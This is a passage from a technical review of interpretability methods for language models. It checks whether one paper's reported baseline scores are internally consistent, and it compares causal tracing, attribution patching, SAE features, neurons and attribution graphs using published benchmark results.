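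### Do the reported numbers fit together?

In the simple case above, random targets would score 2.75, well above the reported 1.032. The example alone doesn't explain this gap, because the reported random score is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the results.

The random baseline is identical on all three datasets. Each dataset has its own graph, with different edges and weights, so a baseline calculated from those graphs should differ at least slightly. Meherab and colleagues may have calculated it once and reused it, or used a method that doesn't depend on the graph.

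The random score is also too low. Suppose the graph method used 20 different targets in each run and the random baseline drew its targets from the same 64 features. On average, 20 out of every 64 random draws would then land on the graph method's own targets, which have an average score of 5.654. The other 44 can't score below zero. The expected random score is therefore at least

(20 / 64) × 5.654 = 1.77

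This is far above 1.032, and the reported spread of 0.034 is much too small for chance to explain the gap. The calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the graph.

We can also check the random score against the number of features without outgoing edges. Let q be the share of the 64 features that have none. In the random baseline, a pair scores 10 when the target has outgoing edges and the comparison feature has none, which happens with probability q(1 − q). These pairs alone add 10q(1 − q) to the expected score. The table compares this contribution with the highest score that 20 different targets could reach.

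| Features with no outgoing edges | Share (q) | Added to the random score by capped pairs | Highest possible score for 20 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 0.59 | 10 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.09 | 10 |
| 16 | 25% | 1.88 | 10 |
| 32 | 50% | 2.50 | 10 |
| 48 | 75% | 1.88 | 8 |
| 57 | 89% | 0.97 | 3.5 |

Capped pairs alone raise the random score above 1.032 when q is between about 12% and 88%. When q is above 88%, at most seven features have outgoing edges, so at least 13 of the 20 targets score zero and the graph method can't score above 3.5.

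According to the appendix, "most randomly-drawn nodes have zero out-degree", so q is above 50%. No value of q above 50% fits both 1.032 and 5.654.

The appendix justifies its statement about most nodes by the sparsity of the graph, but this also doesn't follow. With 63 possible children per feature, an edge density of 5–6% gives each feature about four children on average. If the fit had placed its edges at random without creating loops, only about 12–14% of features would have no children. Most features could still have none, but the edges would then have to be concentrated on fewer than 32 features, with an average of at least seven or eight each.

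Values of q below 12% contradict the appendix and still don't fit well. When both features in a random pair have outgoing edges, their expected score is at least 1, even with the cap, because a ratio r and its inverse 1/r are equally likely and their average is never below 1. If four features lack outgoing edges, the overall expected score is at least 1.46. A graph without loops must have at least one such feature, and even one gives about 1.12. Chance might explain the gap between 1.12 and 1.032, but not the gap between 1.77 and 1.032.

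The spread of the random scores raises the same difficulty. A capped pair contributes 0.5 to the average of 20 pairs, which is 0.45 more than a pair that scores 1. If capped pairs were common, the random score would change by steps of about this size from run to run, but the reported spread is only 0.034.

Some of these conflicts would go away under other assumptions:

- If the graph method reused a small number of targets, at most about eleven, the lower limit of 1.77 would fall below 1.032. The conflict with capped pairs would remain for most values of q.
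- If no feature had an effect as large as 0.01, a pair could include a random feature without children and still not reach the cap. Its score would then depend on the choice of 0.001 as the floor, which is arbitrary. But Δ adds up activations over 300 examples, so effects this small seem unlikely.
- If the random baseline drew both features from those with outgoing edges, while the other methods compared their targets with features from the whole graph, a random score near 1 would be possible. The random row would then measure something different from the other rows.

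The third explanation, or something like it, seems most likely. If so, the order of the other three methods would still hold, but a reader couldn't use the random row to judge how large those methods' scores are.

### The case for the result

Meherab and colleagues disclose their baseline's main weakness and discuss in an appendix note how the floor and the cap affect the score. They also repeated everything with five seeds and ran ablations that changed parts of their own method. Ablations can identify which parts raise the score, which is useful for building on the method, but if they are judged by the same score, they are not evidence that the score tracks anything in GPT-2.

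Real causal tracing would also have been difficult to run, because a question about logical reasoning often has no single subject to corrupt. Any tracing baseline would have needed some adaptation, such as corrupting the whole question and measuring the probability of the right option. This is a fair reason to use a simpler baseline, but it doesn't justify calling that baseline tracing in the paper's abstract.

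Their main defence of the score is that 5.654 is a conservative lower bound. This is arithmetically correct, because the floor raises small denominators and the cap lowers large ratios, so every ratio that either one changes would otherwise have been higher.

However, the argument relies on treating the uncapped average as the true advantage, and that average isn't meaningful here. If a random feature has no children, its effect is zero and the ratio is infinite or undefined. One such pair makes the whole average infinite or undefined, regardless of the other 19, so any finite score would be a "lower bound" on it. In these pairs, the cap also gives a target with an effect of 0.01 the same 10 points as one with an effect of 1,000, so their scores mostly show that the random feature had no children.

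Dividing the average effect of the targets by the average effect of random features would avoid this. In the simple case where half of the features have no outgoing edges, the result is 2 instead of 5.5. This method needs no floor or cap, because the average over many random features is almost never zero.

Meherab and colleagues report that the graphs were specific to each dataset and stable across seeds, so the features at layer 12 probably vary together in a regular way that depends on the type of question. Within the fitted graphs, features with many outgoing edges had larger calculated effects than features with high variance. Researchers could use such a graph to choose which features to test together, but it gives no evidence that the chosen features affect GPT-2's reasoning.

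### Testing the features in GPT-2 itself

A direct test would have taken little compute. Removing each of the 64 features in turn on all 300 prompts takes 19,200 runs of GPT-2 Medium per graph. At 100 runs per second, this is a little over three minutes per graph and 48 minutes for all 15. Yan and colleagues used a baseline of this kind on the same model. They ran the model at least once for each component on every sample to rank components by their individual effects, and their faster search reduced the total time only by a factor of 1.76.

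To find out how features affect one another, researchers have to measure in later layers. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) describes a way to do this in transformers trained on single-cell biological data. The researchers removed one feature at a time on 200 cells and ran the later layers from the altered state. They then used those layers' SAEs to compare each feature's activation there with its value in a normal run.

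An edge in the resulting graph records what changed in the model when the researchers removed a feature. The same procedure would work in GPT-2 Medium with one SAE at layer 12 and another at, say, layer 16. It would still miss some effects, for example when either of two features can compensate for the other's removal.

An intervention can also produce evidence against the proposed method, which is hard to get from a score calculated from the method's own graph. Friedman and Song selected features in Gemma-2-2B by how their role changed after an edit to a fact, then patched those features in the unedited model. They compared these features with equally large sets chosen by activation, by influence in the attribution graph, or at random, and named each baseline after what it computes.

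The researchers' selected features were better than the influence ranking at making the new answer more likely. The two were about equal at suppressing the old answer, and the influence ranking did better after the researchers filtered out features that also changed on unrelated prompts. This mixed result is more informative than a clear win on a score the method is almost certain to do well on.

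### Other methods that use ROME's name

Other authors mostly use "ROME-style" to describe an intervention. The Northeastern course exercise on puns uses causal tracing. *Tracing facts through a language model*, a blog post by aquinf03, does too, applying "ROME-style causal mediation analysis" to the question "What is the capital of France?" in a 16-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters.

The post's procedure differs slightly from the original. It scores each prompt token by adding noise to that token alone and measuring how far the probability of "Paris" falls. "Capital", "of" and "France" had nearly all the effect. As in ordinary causal tracing, the procedure then restores the clean residual stream one layer at a time in a corrupted run. According to aquinf03, layer 8 accounts for 87% of the causal signal, so the MLPs around the middle of the model store the fact.

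That conclusion goes too far, since restoring the whole residual stream can't separate the effects of the MLPs from those of attention. But the post does run the interventions that the label "ROME-style" implies. It also uses the label for a possible later edit to the model's weights, which is a different procedure.

*TimeROME-DLM* (2026) uses the ROME name for a method that both traces and edits facts in masked diffusion models. It extends the three runs of causal tracing to the full denoising process, corrupting the subject at every step and restoring a clean state at a chosen layer and step. The model fills in its own tokens each time, so restoring a state early in the process can change everything that follows. The tracing results determine where to make the edit, which changes the model's activations during use but not its weights.

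The paper reports that facts become recoverable at particular steps in the middle of denoising, and that the residual stream carries them rather than a single early MLP. In the same class of models, Park and Jo found an early site carried mainly by MLPs. The two findings may be compatible, because Park and Jo ran the model only once per prompt and restored ten MLPs together.

Park and Jo, like Lu and colleagues, call their procedure causal tracing, so a reader can tell from the name what they ran.

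*CounterMoral* (2026) tests whether editing methods can change a language model's moral judgments. It describes ROME as a technique that first uses causal mediation analysis to find the relevant layers. In the experiments on GPT-2 XL, however, the researchers skipped that step and edited the default layer in EasyEdit, a software library for model editing, so "ROME" there means the weight edit alone. This is a legitimate use of the name, but a reader who took "ROME" to include tracing would wrongly assume that the experiments provide evidence about where GPT-2 XL stores moral judgments.

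## How do tracing and newer attribution methods compare when tested on the model?

The first comparison between causal tracing and a gradient-based method is in an appendix to the 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues. They compared tracing with integrated gradients on five prompts: three about people, one about a company and one about a brand.

Meng and colleagues compared tracing with integrated gradients. For each hidden state, MLP output and attention output, they averaged the gradient over 50 points and plotted the length of the resulting vector as a heatmap. The tracing heatmaps had a clear peak at the last token of each subject's name, mainly in the MLPs. The integrated gradients heatmaps were scattered and didn't highlight that token or the middle-layer MLPs. Meng and colleagues concluded that tracing is more informative.

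They judged this by eye and treated the pattern tracing found as the correct one. Scoring the methods against each other would require a third measurement, such as how far the right answer's probability falls when the states each method ranks highest are removed.

For MLPs, tracing also restored ten neighbouring layers at once, while integrated gradients scored one layer at a time. Restoring a single MLP output had hardly any effect, so a tracing heatmap of single layers might have looked faint too. The length of a vector is also never negative, so it can't distinguish a state that supports the answer from one that works against it. The appendix therefore shows that the two methods produced different heatmaps for five facts, but not which method better identifies the states that the answer depends on.

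### Keeping or removing the top-ranked parts

A faithfulness test provides the missing measurement. Researchers take the parts that a method ranks highest, which they call a circuit, and keep them as they are on the original prompt. They replace everything else with values from another prompt, or with averages, and rerun the model:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is usually a logit difference. The normal model gives m_full, and a run with every part replaced gives m_none. Suppose the logit difference for "Seattle" over "Paris" is 4 in the normal model and −4 when every part takes its value from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. A circuit that gives a difference of 2 has a faithfulness of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

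Researchers can also replace the circuit and keep everything else. If the logit difference is then 0, the same formula gives 0.5, so the parts outside the circuit can still produce half of the preference for "Seattle". We would expect this if a model can recall a fact in several ways, as Hochman and colleagues found.

Both tests change many parts together, so they can expose a poor set even if a method measured each part's separate effect correctly.

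### Activation patching against its approximations

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used faithfulness to build a public contest, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its four main tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, plus one the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

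One of the benchmark's two tracks compares rankings of the connections between a model's components. Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, so that no single cut-off decides the result. They then calculated the average distance from perfect faithfulness:

distance = average over circuit sizes of |1 − faithfulness|

A distance of 0 is best. Random rankings scored about 0.75. A method gets this score if its circuits recover nothing even with half of the connections, because the calculation uses a straight line from that point to the full model. For the known circuit, the score is the probability that a real connection ranks above a false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than random.

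| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Mask optimisation | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
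| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Mask optimisation works much like the search by Yan and colleagues, and both versions of integrated gradients refine attribution patching.

Surprisingly, attribution patching did far better on Qwen2.5 than activation patching, the method it approximates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that activation patching may have done worse because it is slow and they ran it on fewer examples. They also point out that activation patching tests each connection separately, but attribution patching does too, so this can't explain the gap. Using fewer examples doesn't easily explain activation patching's score of 0.28 on the known circuit either, since noise should pull a score towards 0.5, not below it. Something systematic probably affected that ranking, perhaps the way it ordered connections with negative effects.

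Information flow routes is the closest method here to an observational ranking. It scores a connection by how similar the vector leaving one component is to the vector entering the next, without intervening on the model. It usually beat random rankings but did worse than attribution patching. On names in Llama 3.1 8B, however, it scored 0.84, worse than the 0.74 for random rankings (lower is better).

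These scores are a poor measure of how well a method picks a short list. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 1% of the connections and everything with 2% would have a distance of about 0.015, as good as any in the table. Someone who wants the ten most important features needs a test that uses lists of about that length.

The activation patching in this benchmark also differs from causal tracing. Mueller and colleagues replaced values with those from a second prompt instead of using noise, and they scored connections instead of hidden states. No task in this track requires the model to recall a fact about a named subject. Activation patching was also too slow to run on the two larger models. The results are good evidence that gradient estimates can identify useful circuits, but they don't show how the 2022 tracing procedure would have ranked.

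### Later entries to the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest on the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and the organisers scored them on private test prompts. The table shows the average faithfulness over circuit sizes, where higher is better. A value above 1 means the circuits favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model did.

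| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from three versions of attribution patching with those from a trained mask. Its lead suggests that the methods make partly different mistakes, which averaging reduces. But a high score here only shows that the circuits contain parts that help the model produce the answer. A circuit that omits everything working against "Seattle" would score well even though it misrepresents the model.

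Another team resampled the training prompts and discarded connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. Together with other changes to how the team selected connections, this gave distances of 0.01 to 0.04 on names across all four models. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching, and no method in the contest was best in every test.

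In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested RelP, the relevance-based method, on Llama 3.1 8B using the benchmark's tasks. They call RelP the best-performing attribution method, but their reported scores average 0.084 for RelP and 0.080 for ordinary attribution patching, so the two are about equal on this model.

### Are features better units than neurons?

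A method can rank features well even if features are poor units, so the benchmark's other track tests the units themselves. Researchers train a mask to find the units that carry one concept, then copy those units from one prompt into another. If they have found the units for a city's country, copying them from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should change the model's answer about the country to Japan but leave its answer about the continent as Europe.

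Mueller and colleagues ran this test on cities, using the RAVEL dataset. The table shows the percentage of interventions that had the expected result, averaged over layers.

| Unit | Gemma 2 2B: continent, country, language | Llama 3.1 8B: continent, country, language |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the concept | 75, 57, 63 | 69, 54, 60 |
| Coordinates of the hidden vector | 63, 50, 53 | 64, 52, 57 |
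| SAE features | 64, 48, 52 | 64, 51, 48 |
| The whole vector | 48, 49, 46 | 52, 48, 48 |

SAE features did no better overall than the vector's own coordinates. Directions trained with distributed alignment search did better than both, which is unsurprising because that method learns from examples of the expected result. Their lead still shows that the vectors contain directions for these facts that the SAEs hadn't isolated.

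Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, had run a similar test with four SAEs and 40 cities that the model knew. Each score was the average of the accuracy on the fact that should change and the accuracy on the one that shouldn't. When they tried to change the country at layer 1, the trained directions scored 94, the best SAE 73 and the coordinates 71. The other three SAEs scored between 43 and 59. At layer 5, the best SAE scored 70 and the coordinates 73.

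The coordinates may have been a weak baseline. To change the country, the mask copied 89% of them, which changed the country almost every time but left the continent correct only 46% of the time. Copying the whole vector would probably give a similar result, because the continent stays correct whenever both cities are on the same continent. The best SAE had the same problem, since its mask copied about 71% of the active features.

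Poor reconstruction also hurt some SAEs. Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the state at layer 1 with its reconstruction and changed nothing else. With the best SAE, GPT-2 Small kept 95% of its knowledge of the cities. It kept about half with another SAE and 1% or less with a third SAE. That third SAE still scored over 80% on country questions in the main test, which is hard to reconcile with that loss.

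Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about features. They set features or neurons to zero in Gemma 2 2B and 9B on prompts from ParaRel, a dataset of facts, and measured the share of the right answer's probability that was lost:

loss = (P_before − P_after) / P_before

Removing strongly active features from the residual stream after the MLP gave a loss of about 0.85, roughly 1.9 times the loss from removing neurons. Removing one such feature gave a loss of about 0.6, around three times the loss from removing one neuron.

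Part of this gap may come from the intervention. Chen and colleagues removed a feature by replacing the whole activation with an edited reconstruction, and they don't say in their summary of the procedure whether they added the reconstruction error back. If they didn't, the SAE's reconstruction error affects the features' score but not the neurons'. The residual stream also contains the output of every earlier layer, so its features aren't directly comparable to MLP neurons. Features from the MLP's own activations are a closer match, and their effect was only about 10% smaller.

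Chen and colleagues chose the features by how strongly they activated, so their experiment also tests magnitude ranking. They found features with large effects on the answer, though some of these may only help the model read the subject's name.

### Which neurons?

The word "neuron" has two meanings in these studies. Chaudhary and Geiger use it for a coordinate of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues use it for an entry in the MLP's longer inner vector. They argue that these inner neurons are more natural units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

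Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement, where Marks and colleagues had found far more compact circuits with features than with neurons. Arora and colleagues say that earlier comparisons of this kind used coordinates of the MLP's output. They ranked units in Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four templates, then tested the circuits on 40 new pairs per template, replacing every unit outside the circuit with its average.

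Using inner neurons instead of output coordinates made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, SAE features gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores both when keeping only the circuit and when removing it. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons came close to SAE features.

The advantage that Marks and colleagues found for features therefore depended partly on which neurons they used for comparison and on the ranking method. SAEs can still be useful, since a feature may be easier to interpret than a neuron. When Chen and colleagues had a language model predict activations from written descriptions, its predictions were about four times as accurate for features as for neurons. But a study that reports compact circuits of features should include inner neurons as a baseline.

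Besides subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues traced factual recall, using 50 questions about state capitals. For the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons with high scores and sorted 23 of them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, produced the capitals of other states. Changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions. This is stronger evidence than the Dallas results, because the researchers chose the neurons and the strength of each change for the Dallas example.

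### Explaining a probe instead of the model

Gradient-based scores can also fail because they explain the wrong thing. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested three methods on SAE features at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small: SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over the possible orders in which features change from typical values to their actual ones. Gradient-times-input uses the slope at a single point.

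They trained probes to predict whether a film review was positive and used the three methods to score each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction. They then intervened on the features in GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". The table shows rank correlations between the scores and the effects of steering for 116 features, using a probe with one hidden layer.

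| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the first two correlations with size were significant after correction for multiple tests. The three methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods isn't evidence that any of them finds causes.

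The agreement makes sense because all three methods explain the same probe. The probe is a separate network, and GPT-2 may not use the features the probe relies on. The study is therefore a weak test of attribution patching, which uses the model's own output. Attribution patching predicted the direction of effects well in Guo, Li and Chen's experiments.

The study's most useful result for ranking features comes from controlling for whether features are active. For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP scores for that sentence with scores averaged over many sentences, this time against the effects of setting features to zero. With a linear probe, the sentence's own scores had an average correlation of 0.414 with the size of the effects, and the averaged scores had −0.269. But many features with high average scores were inactive in any given sentence, so removing them did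 nothing. Among active features, the correlations were 0.202 and 0.285, so the sentence's own scores had seemed better because they reflected which features were active.

They also edited sentences to create changes with a known cause. When they added a phrase that expressed a sentiment, SHAP separated the features that had changed from the others with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentiment word, the score was 0.520. They suggest this score was low because a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another likely reason is that the deleted word's feature is now off, as it is in most sentences, so comparing it with its typical value gives it almost no attribution.

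### Features near the cut-off

Attribution graphs predict how changing one feature affects others in later layers. Li (2026) tested such predictions on small Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. The sparse autoencoders used in the tests keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero.

Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three features have scores of 5.00, 2.00 and 1.95. If an intervention lowers the second score to 1.90, the third feature replaces the second. The second activation falls from 2.00 to 0, and the third rises from 0 to 1.95. A standard graph holds the set of active features fixed, so it predicts that the second activation will fall by 0.10 and the third will not change.

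Across five pairs of public SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. On the main pair, the graph's typical error was 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Li then added the predicted changes to every feature's score and selected the highest-scoring features again, which lowered the error to 0.121.

The corrected graph predicted the features more accurately than the standard graph, but it was less accurate on the model's output. Li put the predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the right verb form on 4,893 interventions. The average error in this preference was 0.146 with the standard graph, 0.285 with the corrected graph and 0.237 when predicting no change. When one feature replaces another in the model, the SAE's reconstruction error also changes and cancels much of the jump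 caused by the replacement. Li's test kept the old reconstruction error, so this cancellation did not occur.

The cut-off also makes graphs hard to compare between SAEs. Li trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and tried to rebuild one SAE's graph from another's. Li recovered 85% of the graph with all of the second SAE's features, but only 47% with just its active ones. Much of the missing part was on features just below the cut-off. So a feature can be missing from a graph because its score fell slightly short, even if the model's computation is the same.

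These problems may be specific to this type of SAE. In the one SAE pair that used ReLU, features that switched on or off accounted for only about 5% of the change, and the standard graph's error was 0.075. Li also tested the output on only one task and one SAE pair.

### A fair tracing baseline for features

None of these studies compares feature-level causal tracing with variance ranking. The requirements below for such a comparison are inferred from their results and earlier ones, not taken from a published standard.

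1. Corrupt and restore features in the model itself. Researchers would restore one feature at a time in prompts with a swapped subject. They would add the SAE's reconstruction error back, because Chaudhary and Geiger found that reconstruction alone could remove half or more of what GPT-2 Small knew about the cities.

2. Use the same candidate features, prompts and intervention budget for every method. Mueller and colleagues ran activation patching on fewer examples, so its poor score on Qwen2.5 may reflect the sample more than the method. With a budget of 30,000 restored runs, tracing could test 100 features on 300 prompts or 1,000 features on 30. An attribution method that checks its estimates by intervention should get the same number of runs. Variance ranking needs no interventions to choose features, so the paper should report the difference in compute.

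3. Test the chosen features together. Each method would supply, say, its top 5, 10 and 20 features. Researchers would remove each set from the clean run and restore it in the corrupted run, because a set can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. The hybrid ensemble's lead over activation patching in the shared task suggests that ranking parts by their separate effects doesn't always give the best set.

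4. Measure the effect in the model's output, such as the logit difference between "Seattle" and a named wrong city. Li's corrected graph predicted features better and the output worse, and the scores that Xie and Al-Moubayed took from a probe were a poor guide to GPT-2. The Causal Fidelity Score doesn't meet this requirement.

5. Include random features that are as active as the chosen ones on the same prompts. Xie and Al-Moubayed's control shows why, since a method can appear to find important features just by avoiding inactive ones. If removing the top ten features by variance lowers the logit difference by 1.2 and removing ten equally active random features lowers it by 1.1, the ranking has added very little.

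6. Choose features on one set of prompts and test them on another with different subjects. The private test set in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark uses new names for this reason. Small test sets also need error bars. On 50 multiple-choice questions for Llama 3.1 8B, attribution patching had a distance of 0.18 on the public set and 0.09 on the private one. Repeating the comparison with a second SAE would show whether the result depends on one training run, as Li's graphs partly did.

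7. Report variance ranking under its own name, in a separate row from tracing. It could do well, since the strongly active features that Chen and colleagues removed had large effects. Information flow routes, another method that doesn't intervene, ranged from clearly better than random to worse than random, depending on the task and model. A separate row would let readers compare variance ranking with tracing directly.
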